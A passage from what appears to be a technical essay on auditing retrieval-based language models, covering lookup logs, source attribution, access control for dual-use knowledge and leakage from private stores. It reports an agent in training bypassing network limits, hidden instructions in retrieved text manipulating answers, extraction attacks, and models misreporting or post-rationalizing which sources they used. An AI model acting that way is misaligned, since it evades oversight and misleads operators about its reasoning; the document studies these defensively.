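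Finding the entries for a fact is harder than in the older design, where an operator can search for "Napoleon" and "birthplace" along with their aliases. In Co-LMLM, an operator can search only the index's values as text. Searching for "Ajaccio" would find the entries for Napoleon's birthplace, but also those that give the town as the capital of Corsica or the location of an airport. The operator would have to separate them by reading the source documents, or by searching for keys near the question's vector, which again requires choosing a radius.

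When no entry reaches Co-LMLM's similarity threshold of 0.7, the model continues writing without one. Feldman and colleagues chose this design so that the model could answer questions the store doesn't cover. After a deletion, the model will therefore guess, or draw on whatever its weights contain, instead of declining to answer.

### What the law asks for

The right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers only living people and has exceptions, such as freedom of expression. Min and colleagues noted in 2023 that how the regulation applies to training language models was still debated.

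The right applies to a person's data however many entries contain it, so an operator who deletes a single triple while ten paraphrases remain has not obviously complied, even if the model's weights retain no trace of the fact. Raeesi and Roed similarly conclude that operators handling data-deletion requests need a procedure that searches for other wordings of the same fact as well as aliases. With a readable store, the operator can at least show which entries the search found and that they are gone, while for the weights the operator can offer only test results.

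## Logging lookups and attributing answers to sources

Correcting an entry in the store changes only future answers. An operator who wants to find people who already received the old answer needs a record of past lookups. Keeping that record is premise 2 of the safety argument. Premise 3 is that people can trace an output to the entries it came from. The record alone is not enough for this, because the model might have written "Ajaccio" even if the store had not returned it.

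### What a lookup log contains

The log needs one record per lookup. For a store of readable triples, a record might look like this invented one:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| User | Account 4172 |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:31 |
| Query | (Napoleon, birthplace) |
| Entries returned | Entry 88104, "Corte", similarity 0.97 |
| Store version | Release 12 |
| Output | "Napoleon was born in Corte, in central Corsica." |

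The log should record the store version because entries change. Without it, the operator would know that the store returned entry 88104 but not what the entry contained in March. Repeating the lookup later also requires the version of the core model and the search settings, such as the similarity threshold. The log should include failed lookups too, since they reveal what people ask about that the store doesn't cover.

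Suppose a reviewer discovers in June that entry 88104 has given the wrong town, "Corte", since release 12. The reviewer can search for the entry's number to find the accounts that received it, then check the saved outputs to see which answers repeated the mistake. The operator of an ordinary model could search saved questions and answers for "Corte", but would miss answers that the error affected only indirectly, such as an itinerary that sends someone to the wrong museum. The search also wouldn't identify a source to fix.

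A reviewer can use the same records to see which sources the system relies on. If two thirds of the lookups about a drug return pages from its manufacturer, the reviewer knows to check those pages first. These counts are easiest to interpret when the system makes few lookups. A kNN-LM that retrieves 100 neighbours for every token would retrieve 50,000 entries, many of them repeats, for a 500-token answer.

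To find stale sources, an operator needs dates and histories on the entries themselves as well as a log. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, sets out a research agenda for knowledge bases that would record this information for every claim. The record would include the claim's source, the source's release number, and a status such as admitted, superseded, retracted or contested. It would also show whether people curated the claim, a program computed it, or a named model version extracted it from text. An operator could then list every lookup that returned a claim after its source had retracted it. Zappa also wants the store to include a list of the subjects it covers and how current each part is, so that a failed lookup can be distinguished from a fact that doesn't exist.

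### What happens outside the log

The log has no record of facts that the core model recalls from its weights. A program can catch some of these cases by comparing each output with its lookups and flagging names, dates and numbers that no returned entry contains. In an LMLM, a confident answer after a failed lookup is a clearer sign, such as when the model names a town after the program has inserted "unknown". Neither check shows whether the model remembered the answer, guessed it, or took it from the user's question.

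A lookup log does not show which of the retrieved entries the model used. The model may ignore an entry because it is irrelevant, because the weights favour another answer, or because training rewarded leaving something out, and the log looks the same in each case. This is why Raeesi and Roed could not rely on retrieval traces alone in their deletion audit.

The log also records only lookups in the store. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI disclosed that in September 2026 an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot despite limits on its network access. A lookup log would not record anything the agent learned this way. Because the log can't show whether a model used other connections, an operator has to monitor all of them before treating the log as complete.

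### Retrieved, supporting and causing

When people say that an answer "came from" a source, they may mean that the system retrieved the source, that the source supports the answer, or that the source caused it. For example, a RAG system asked where Napoleon was born might retrieve a biography that names Ajaccio as his birthplace and a travel guide that praises the town's beaches, then answer "Ajaccio". Only the biography supports that answer, and if the model's weights already held the fact, it may be that neither passage caused it.

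The log shows which sources the model retrieved, but not whether they support the answer or caused it. Checking support requires reading the source, which developers often automate with a classifier that judges whether one text implies another. Checking whether a source caused the answer requires an intervention, such as removing the source and running the model again.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a faithful citation as one that meets all three conditions. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from its weights and then searches the passages for something to cite. The resulting citation can still be correct. The biography does name Ajaccio, for example, so a reader who checks that citation will find nothing wrong.

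A source can also cause an answer without supporting it. A model that misreads the biography might answer with the birthplace of Napoleon's father. A search for supporting text would find nothing, but a search for causes would find the sentence the model misread. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind of search corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. A reader checking whether an answer is true mostly needs corroborative attribution, but an auditor needs contributive attribution to find out which entry produced an error or whether a restricted entry influenced an answer.

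However, the removal test can miss a passage the model used, because it only shows whether the model needed that passage to give its answer. If the weights and the biography both contain "Ajaccio", removing the biography doesn't change the answer, even if the network copied the word from it. Keeping facts out of the weights therefore matters for attribution as well as deletion, because this ambiguity doesn't arise when the store holds the only copy of a fact.

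### When a source's share differs from its effect

A kNN-LM's prediction is a sum, and each stored entry adds a visible part to it. This makes the kNN-LM look like the easiest case for attribution, and it is why Min and colleagues present attribution as a built-in feature of their store. But the part an entry adds isn't the same as how much the prediction would change if the entry were removed.

Suppose the search returns three neighbours. Two were followed by "Ajaccio", with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and one was followed by "Corte", with a weight of 0.2. The network alone gives "Ajaccio" a probability of 0.05, and λ is 0.7. Then

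P(Ajaccio) = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.035 + 0.24 = 0.275

The top neighbour supplies 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 of this probability, more than half. If the operator removes it, the remaining neighbours' weights must be rescaled to add up to 1, which raises the other "Ajaccio" entry from 0.3 to 0.6. The total becomes 0.035 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.215, so removing an entry that supplied 0.15 lowers the probability by only 0.06.

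| Entries removed | P(Ajaccio) | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | |
| Top neighbour | 0.215 | 0.060 |
| Second neighbour | 0.249 | 0.026 |
| Both | 0.035 | 0.240 |

The two entries partly substitute for each other, so removing both has almost three times the effect of the two separate removals combined. A real search would also fill the gap with the next-closest entry, which could make the fall smaller or larger depending on the word that followed that entry.

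The right number depends on what the operator needs it for. The shares may be reasonable for dividing a payment among copyright owners, since they add up to a whole. But to decide whether to delete an entry, the operator needs to know the effect of deleting it, which the log contains only if someone has rerun the search without that entry.

### Testing whether citations are faithful

A RAG system's answer can't be split into a sum of contributions from each retrieved passage. Developers usually have the model cite its passages instead, and they can log these citations with the answer. Wallat and colleagues tested whether such citations are faithful in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically to give cited answers.

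Researchers had a language model answer real search questions from five Wikipedia passages. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a passage that did not support the claim, and asked the question again. A model that cites the passages it relied on should not cite that passage merely because the phrase was added.

When the new answer repeated the original phrase, Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That is too strong, because the 57% measures how often the model cited a passage with a planted phrase and doesn't show how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

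Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. They then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

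The control measures how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites passage | words planted) − P(cites passage | no words planted)

For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the second term is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and, with deterministic decoding, the original answer. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of the altered passage counts, the raw rate is 79% to 90%, but the rate without the planted words is 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the model already cited. Counting only citations attached to the planted claim gives a more sensible estimate of 11 to 20 percentage points.

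On Khan and Bhuyan's main measure, with retrieved but uncited passages, the citation followed the planted words in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% on one based on web text. The web answers were longer, but Khan and Bhuyan couldn't tell whether that explained the difference. They conclude that nobody should quote a rate from a single collection of texts as a property of the model.

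These rates are far below 57%, but they don't show that the smaller model cites more faithfully, because the phrases, search methods and scoring all differed. Command R+ could also cite several sources for one statement, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the planted words had to displace the correct source.

They also acknowledge another reading of their results. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage did contain some of the answer's words, so citing it might count as following instructions. They did not check the cases by hand. The cartoon example fits this reading poorly, because its four words stop before the role and so don't answer the question. A citation that stays with the biography isn't necessarily faithful either, because a model that already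 had Ajaccio in its weights could have found the biography by the same word matching.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, rewarding mainly correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. However, it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so their citations might be better in normal use. The result is still what one would expect from a reward that doesn't depend on which passage the model cites.

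### Removing sources and running the model again

Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the model's own citations aside and measure causes directly. Their method, ContextCite, treats each sentence of the retrieved text as a source. It removes a random half or so of the sentences, computes how probable the original answer would have been from the remaining ones, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

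log( p / (1−p) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, v_i is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was removed, and the weight w_i is that sentence's score. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with all the sentences present, and the biography's sentence has a score of 3. The left side is then about 2.2 with the sentence and −0.8 without it, so removing the sentence lowers the probability to about 0.31.

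Testing each sentence separately would take one run per sentence. ContextCite needs fewer runs because most statements depend on only a few sentences, and its fitting procedure, LASSO, favours solutions in which most scores are zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models with up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks. Removing the sentences that ContextCite scored highest generally lowered the answer's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by other methods, such as similarity to the answer or the model's attention weights.

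The method could also help operators trace a strange answer to a malicious entry. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the retrieved text, and when these manipulated the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The equation adds up separate effects, so it can fail when several sources contain the same fact. If three passages mention Ajaccio, removing one or two may change nothing, and no single sentence looks important. Retrieval makes such repetition quite likely. In one of Khan and Bhuyan's question sets, all five passages came from the same document for 37% of the questions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few runs to check whether the equation predicts them. If it doesn't, the operator shouldn't rely on the scores.

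ContextCite can also miss sources that an answer uses indirectly. In the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence, which the test keeps in place. ContextCite may therefore find no source for the age, even though it ultimately depends on a retrieved birth year. The test also takes about 32 times as much computation as the original answer, but an operator can wait to run it until someone questions an answer, provided that the log has saved everything needed to repeat it.

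The same idea is much simpler to apply in an LMLM, because each lookup inserts one short value. An operator could replace "Ajaccio" with "Corte" in the returned value, leave everything else unchanged, and let the model continue. If the model writes "Corte", the entry determined the town. If it still writes "Ajaccio", the weights overrode the store.

### When the store and the weights disagree

The source of an answer is easier to identify when the model's weights and a passage disagree. If the weights favour Ajaccio and the passage favours Corte, the answer shows which one prevailed. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) used such disagreements to study how often outside information changes a model's answer and whether the model reports it.

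They asked each question with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, then four more times without it. They classed the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the information present and at most once in the four repeats. They classed it as non-influential if the model rejected the suggested answer, or gave it at least three times without the information. They left the remaining cases unscored.

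In the main tests, the information was a hesitant suggestion from the user. On trivia questions that the model could answer correctly unaided, a wrong suggestion led to a wrong answer in 19% of cases for Qwen3-8B, 12% for Qwen3-14B, and 51% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wrong suggestions influenced fewer of the eleven frontier models' answers, between 0.6% and 5.9% on trivia and between 3.1% and 11.8% on questions about common misconceptions. A retrieved passage might well influence a model more than an unsure user does, so these figures don't show how often a wrong entry in a store would override a model's correct answer.

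Zhou and colleagues also told the models to end each answer with a line naming any information it depended on. Claude Opus 5.5 named the suggestion in only 10% of the cases where it had been influential, and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 named it in 55% of those cases, but also in 23% of cases where it made no difference. The frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on influential and non-influential cases. Random guessing scores 0.50.

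When the information looks more like a lookup, models can instead overreport its influence. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B what looked like the top result of a web search. The model named the result in 94% of cases where it had changed the answer and in 49% of cases where it hadn't. It also tended to credit passages that had made no difference. An operator who trusted such statements would overestimate how much the system relies on its store rather than its weights.

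Training can make these self-reports more accurate. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the models on their own answers, after correcting the final line to match the result of the removal test. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on user suggestions, and from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on passages from a separate benchmark that were written to argue for false answers. But the training has to cover more than one kind of source, because a version trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting its use of search results, falling from 0.72 to 0.53. For high-stakes settings, Zhou and colleagues recommend using self-reports to supplement repeated runs, not replace them. That seems right, since a log of self-reports that are wrong one time in six would help in deciding which answers to investigate but would be poor evidence about any one of them.

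### Tracing an answer to training data

Ordinary models also allow some of this, though according to Premise 6, none of it to the same degree. One approach is to search their training text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, finds long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training text and displays the documents that contain them.

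A match between a model's answer and a training document shows that the model could have learned those words there, and lets a reader check whether the document supports them, but it doesn't show that this document caused the answer. Thousands of documents may contain "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio", and the model would probably give the same answer if any one of them had been missing. A search for exact words can also miss a decisive document that worded the fact differently. The search also requires the full training text, which few developers of leading models publish.

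Influence functions address cause. They estimate how an answer would change if one training example had been missing, without training the model again. Suppose training has minimised the average loss over n examples. For an example z with loss ℓ(z), the estimated effect of removing it on an answer's log-probability is

Δ log p(answer) ≈ (1/n) · ∇log p(answer)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

The last term is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest as the weights change. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse converts that direction into the shift in the weights that leaving out the example would cause. The first gradient converts that shift into a change in the answer.

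The formula gives an approximation, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose the model learns the average of 1, 2 and 6 by minimising squared error, so the weight is 3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 would lower the weight by 1, but the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the weight would actually fall by 1.5. For simple models, the estimate improves as the number of examples grows. For a network with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Training also usually stops before the loss reaches the minimum that the formula assumes.

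Another method, datamodels, uses experiments instead of the formula. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that it fits almost the same kind of equation as ContextCite, but each v_i records whether a training example was included. ContextCite runs a finished model once more for each new selection of sources, while datamodels require training a model on each new selection of examples, which is infeasible for a large language model.

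A store's clearest advantage in attribution is that an operator can remove an entry and see the actual effect on an answer within seconds. A developer who wants to know the effect of a training document has to settle for an estimate that takes too much compute to check. Min and colleagues similarly write that attribution to training data lacks guarantees and is hard to scale. But the advantage covers only what the store contributes. The core model's grammar, general knowledge and ways of combining facts come from training data, so attributing those parts of an answer still requires the weaker estimates.

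### Requiring a source for every statement

A developer could avoid the difficulty of tracing answers afterward by preventing the system from making statements that have no source. Zappa proposes a "large knowledge model" that would output references to claims in a store instead of writing factual statements as free text. A program would then turn the references into sentences. Every statement would have to trace back to a validated claim or a recorded operation, such as a calculation. The system would mark any other statement as a proposal awaiting validation, or withhold it.

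For a question about Napoleon, the model might output a reference to the claim about his birthplace, and the program would print "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio". The claim would determine the wording, since the program would have nothing else to print. An LMLM does this for a single value, while Zappa would extend it to the whole statement. An auditor could check the guarantee by calculating the percentage of statements that trace back to a claim or an operation, which should be 100%, excluding any marked as proposals.

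The guarantee would not cover the choice of claims, because the weights would still determine which references the model outputs. A model might use what it learned about Napoleon in training to select the right claim. It could also leave out a claim that would change the reader's mind. And a validated claim can be false, in which case the system would repeat it with a proper citation.

Zappa has not built such a model, and leaves open whether one could write fluently enough to be useful. He is even less certain that training on validated claims could compete with training on text at very large scale. The proposal is most plausible for narrow reference work, where readers might accept stilted prose and frequent refusals. Explanations and arguments would be harder, because much of their content is in how each statement relates to the next, and the store would need claims about those relationships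 too.

### Who may read the log

The same log that identifies everyone who received a wrong answer can also reveal what every user asked. For example, lookups about a rare disease, a divorce lawyer and a debt charity from one account reveal a lot about its owner. How much the log exposes depends partly on the system's design. A RAG system may search with the user's own question, including any personal details in it, whereas an LMLM writes a short query that usually leaves them out. Co-LMLM's vector queries are harder to read, but the returned entries still reveal the subject.

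Replacing users' names with numbers provides limited protection. In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches in this form, and *New York Times* reporters soon identified one of the users from her searches. The risk comes from linking many queries to the same person, which is what an investigator of misuse wants to do.

Different readers need different parts of the log. A reviewer checking for stale sources needs to see which entries were looked up and how often, but not by whom. A reviewer tracing the effects of an error needs to contact the people affected, but a separate office could do this without showing the reviewer their names. Only an investigation of a particular user's behaviour needs names and queries together, and an operator could require a stated reason and a second person's approval for that. The operator should also record each time someone reads the log, and delete the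 links to users once they are no longer needed. Deleting them early protects more people but leaves less time to discover an error and notify those who received it.

The log also complicates deletion. After the operator deletes a fact from the store, it survives in any log record that contains the value a lookup returned, and in any old release of the store kept to repeat past lookups. The operator could log only entry numbers and also remove deleted entries from old releases. The log would then still show who received entry 88104, but nobody could repeat the lookup to find out whether the entry had caused the answer.

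## Restricting who can retrieve what

Deleting an entry takes it away from everyone, including people with good reasons to use it. For dual-use knowledge, an operator would usually prefer to keep the entry and control who can look it up. Premise 4 of the safety argument is that a store allows this. All users could share one core model, with some entries available only to certain users.

In permission-aware retrieval, each entry carries a label that lists who may read it, each user has a clearance, and a program compares the two at every lookup. Most organisations assign clearances by role instead of by person. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, a system for role-based access to vector databases, define the documents open to a user u as

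acc(u) = ⋃ φ(r), over every role r that u holds

where φ(r) is the set of documents that role r may read. Someone with two roles can therefore read everything that either role allows. Roles reduce the work of administration, because a company may have tens of thousands of users but only tens or hundreds of roles.

### The same question from two users

Suppose a vetted virology laboratory and a member of the public both ask how a certain virus spreads between animals. The store contains textbook pages that anyone may read and detailed experimental reports restricted to vetted laboratories. The program retrieves the five passages closest to the question, four from restricted reports and one from a textbook page.

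If the filter runs before the search, the program leaves out the restricted reports when the member of the public asks, and the answer draws on the five closest open passages. The laboratory's answer draws on the four reports and the textbook page. If the filter runs after the search, both users' searches return the four reports and the textbook page, and the program then discards the reports for the member of the public. In either case, the core model should receive only permitted text.

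Filtering before retrieval is safer because fewer programs handle restricted reports. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after retrieval "insufficient alone", since the store has already released the restricted passage and only the filter keeps it from the model. Any program that runs between the search and the filter, such as one that reorders or caches results, also receives the restricted reports and could expose them through a bug. Neither order helps if a report is mislabeled.

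A filter that runs after the search can also leak information when it works correctly. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) studied three widely used databases that can search all their records and then hide the ones a user may not see. The hidden records still affected how long a query took or how the permitted results scored. Espiritu and Cash showed that a user with limited permissions could sometimes use these effects to recover whole hidden records, and call this kind of filtering fundamentally flawed where users can send expressive queries.

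A chatbot user has less control over the database query, so the risk is probably lower. But the scoring problem could affect RAG systems that search with BM25. If the system calculates how rare each word is across the whole store, the restricted reports influence the ranking of the open ones.

### What filtering first costs

Searching only the permitted entries can be slow. PostgreSQL can apply its access policy before the rest of a query, but Espiritu and Cash explain that this often prevents the database from using its index, so it has to scan the whole table. Vector stores have a similar problem. Many use an index called HNSW, which speeds up searches by linking each vector to some of its neighbours in advance. A search can then follow the links instead of comparing the query with every entry, but the program prepares those links for all the entries together.

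Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate the cost of using one shared index and filtering afterwards. Their inflation factor is

λ = (entries in the index) / (entries in the index that the role may read), rounded up

If a role may read 200 of 10,000 entries, λ is 50, so a search that normally keeps 100 candidates has to keep 5,000 to find enough permitted ones. The alternative is a separate index for each role, which contains only entries the role may read but duplicates every entry that several roles share. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, separate indexes took 27 times as much storage as a shared one.

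HoneyBee is a compromise that copies only some entries. Zhong and colleagues report searches up to six times as fast as filtering a shared index, for 1.4 times the storage. Han and colleagues report that VEDA was 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee in one set of tests. Both results are the designers' own measurements, and speed was the main aim. Both systems give up some protection to recover part of the speed, because they still let some searches run over entries that the user may not read and remove those entries later.

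Efficiency and safety can conflict in the virology store. Suppose the member of the public may read 99% of it. Han and colleagues find that a shared index with late filtering is more efficient when a role may read most of the data, so efficiency alone favours late filtering for the user from whom the operator wants to hide something. The 99% figure is also misleading, because the restricted entries cluster around certain questions. In the example, they were four of the five entries closest to the question.

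If only one class of entries is restricted, nothing needs to be duplicated. The operator can put the open entries in one index and the restricted reports in another. The member of the public searches only the first, the laboratory searches both, and a program merges the laboratory's results. Duplication takes up a lot of storage when many roles overlap, as they might for a company's personnel files but might not for a small body of dual-use knowledge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise recommends separating the most sensitive material and filtering the rest by label.

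For a member of the public, a restricted entry is in effect deleted, so, as with deletion, neighbouring entries can still reveal its content. If an open review article repeats the key result of a restricted report, the filter will let the review through, so every paraphrase of that result needs the same label as the report. Stores that link entries into a graph also need a check at each link, because a search can start from an open entry and reach a restricted one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system called Retrieval Pivot that makes this check at every step.

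The operator also has to decide what to tell a user whose search matches restricted material. Disclosing that the material exists would help a legitimate researcher apply for access, but it would also alert everyone else to it.

### Trusting the model to withhold

An operator could skip the filter, give the model every passage, and instruct it to reveal only what the user may know. *Contextual Candour* (2026) measured how well this works on GRADIENT, a dataset that tests disclosure to users with different roles. With instructions alone, Qwen-2.5-14B had a leak rate of 46.5%. The rate fell to 33.8% when the model checked its own answers in a second pass, and to 10.4% when the stronger GPT-5.1 checked them. Reinforcement learning on the disclosure task reduced it to 6.3%.

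That is a large improvement, but a 6.3% leak rate would be unacceptable for material that could help cause serious harm. A working filter would have kept the restricted passages out of the model's input. The trained model is more useful when one passage mixes open and restricted details, or when one user should get a vague answer and another an exact one, because a filter on whole entries cannot handle either case.

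Other researchers build permissions further into the model. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes Permissioned LLMs, a method by Jayaraman and colleagues that fine-tunes models on data divided by domain, such as finance. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and, while the model answers, moves its internal state towards states typical of the user's permission level. These methods could also restrict what a model recalls from its weights, which a filter on the store cannot do. But with a filter, the lookup log shows whether the store returned an entry.

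### What a private store reveals through its answers

Even when users can't read a store directly, they may be able to recover its contents from the model's answers. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, tested this on kNN-LMs, using about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron as the private data. They assumed that a company offers the model to the public but keeps the store and the weights private. They counted how many phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses an outsider could recover, and how many of the outsider's 5,000 best attempts closely matched a private email.

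| Model | Perplexity on the emails | Identifiers recovered | Close matches to an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, no store | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned on the emails, no store | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with the emails in its store | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Fine-tuned model with the emails in its store | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a private store increases both kinds of leakage compared with training on the same data. The table supports this for identifiers, although the difference is small (35 against 28). For whole emails, the store alone leaked slightly less than fine-tuning, and the total rose only when the company used both.

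The comparison between the first and third rows matters more for access control. The public model leaked nothing from the emails until it had the store. Every user could then look up any entry through the system, so the emails had no real access restriction, even though nobody could open the store directly. Excluding private entries from public lookups would give those users the results in the first row. Leakage would fall to zero, but perplexity would rise from 18.41 to 30.28, because the private entries also helped the model predict the text of emails.

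To keep more of the benefit, Huang and colleagues replaced each identifier they could recognise with a harmless substitute, both in the store and in the data used to fine-tune the network. When the substitutes were random public identifiers, no private ones leaked, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. They also tried separate networks for the stored keys and the user's query. Cleaning only the query network's training data stopped nearly all the leakage, but cleaning only the key network's data left between 16 and 23 identifiers recoverable. The query network also makes the model's own predictions, so it can leak what it memorised even without the store.

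Whole emails were much harder to protect, because no program can mark in advance every sentence that someone might want to keep private. Replacing the private store with a public one, while keeping the fine-tuned network, reduced close matches from 656 to 561, but perplexity rose to 21.46, which is worse than with no store. One combination of networks reduced close matches to 54, but its perplexity of 31.57 was worse than that of the public model, which had not been trained on any emails. Fine-tuning with differential privacy still produced 540 close matches. None of these methods kept the emails both useful and safe, and Huang and colleagues call the methods preliminary.

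The same difficulty appears in research on RAG, where the model can repeat whole passages. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage across fourteen language models and four datasets. Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more, and changes that made answers more faithful to the retrieved text could also increase leakage. This is awkward for developers of an auditable store, who want answers to stay close to its entries.

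Defences that act after an entry becomes searchable have had limited success. *RAG-CT* (2026) found that rewriting the user's query or summarising the retrieved text reduced leaks of personal data only marginally. Another defence returns only passages that closely match the question, but *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) found that a threshold strict enough to remove about half of the relevant documents still left an extraction rate of 24.6%.

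Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 studies of RAG defences and found that the main measure in only 21 was whether protected content reached a user or could be reconstructed. In their own experiment, a guard that stopped the model from copying short runs of text eliminated verbatim copying of 20 tokens or more, but someone who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. That guard might satisfy a copyright owner, but not a biosecurity reviewer who needs the facts themselves to stay hidden.

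Access controls look better in the same review. An adaptive attacker recovered the protected information in 4% of the studies that measured blocked access, compared with 38% of those that measured copied text. But few of the 118 studies tested an attacker who could ask follow-up questions, so some controls that appear to work may not have been seriously tested.

### Recovering text from stored vectors

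Researchers can train a network to turn a vector, which looks like a meaningless list of numbers, back into an approximation of the text it represents. An operator who protects the vectors less carefully than the text therefore risks exposing what the text says. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues (2025) in which the reconstructed text scored 83 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. Encrypting the vectors in a way that preserved the distances between them, so that searches still worked, reduced the score to 12.

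Doing this requires the vectors themselves, which ordinary users don't have, so the attacker is more likely to be an employee, an intruder or a company that hosts the index. Hiding the vectors from the host may not be enough. Li and colleagues, also in the review, showed that a host could work out some of the links between documents by watching which parts of the index each search visited. Their defence reduced the share of links recovered from 18.3% to 6.8%, but it also made searches miss more relevant documents.

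How much this matters depends on what else is in the store. Co-LMLM keeps its values as plain text, so anyone who copied its index could read "Ajaccio" without reconstructing anything. The vectors might add context, such as that the town was Napoleon's birthplace. The queries in its lookup log are also vectors, so they might reveal similar information. These vectors come from the core model's internal state rather than an ordinary text encoder, so a reconstruction network would have to be trained on them, and its accuracy could be quite different.

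Deleting a vector may not erase it, because some indexes only mark it as removed and keep it until someone rebuilds the index. Liu and colleagues report that Chakraborttii and colleagues (2026) recovered text from such leftover vectors. Changing the encryption keys on a schedule reduced recovery from 0.207 to 0.000 on ROUGE-L, an overlap score between 0 and 1. On clinical notes, recovery was only 0.009 even without a defence, because the reconstruction network handled medical language badly. That low score is therefore not evidence that a hospital's vectors are safe.

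### When permitted facts imply a restricted one

Labels apply to individual entries, but a restricted fact may follow from several entries that each look harmless. Suppose an operator wants to hide which city a code name refers to, but three open entries give the city's distances from Sydney and two other known places. The first distance places the city on a circle around Sydney, the second narrows it to at most two points, and the third usually determines which point is right. None of the entries names the city, so a reviewer who labels them one at a time would probably approve all three.

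In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) used this kind of puzzle to study whether a model could infer a fact that developers had removed from its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". When they asked for a place's real name, with none of the distances in the prompt, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. It could also answer questions that depended on the place's identity, such as what food people commonly eat there.

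The five hidden cities were all famous, which made them easier to guess than obscure towns. Results on the other tasks, such as working out a mathematical function from examples, were uneven. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

The experiment applies more directly to weights than to stores, because the evidence was in the training data. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt, which is closer to retrieval, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. That failure is weak reassurance for the operator of a store, because the researchers did not let the model reason in writing before it answered, and they note that GPT-4 did better in preliminary tests. Later models routinely reason at length, and one that retrieved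 three distances could work out the city's location from them. *Permit* (2026) names this ability to recombine or infer information as one way that systems leak despite filtering their documents.

Role-based access can make the problem worse, because a user with two roles can read everything that either role allows and may infer something from the combination that neither role's administrator meant to reveal. An operator could restrict one of the three distances, but would have to notice the inference first, and people who need that distance for ordinary reasons would lose it. As a partial alternative, if someone has identified a sensitive combination, a program can monitor the log and raise an alert when one account retrieves all its parts. This check will miss a group of users who retrieve one part each, and any part that a user gets from outside the store.

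### Removing the restricted knowledge from training

Controls on the store do not affect what the core model can answer from its weights (parametric leakage), so a developer who wants to restrict access to virology reports must also keep their contents out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data can do this for a whole subject.

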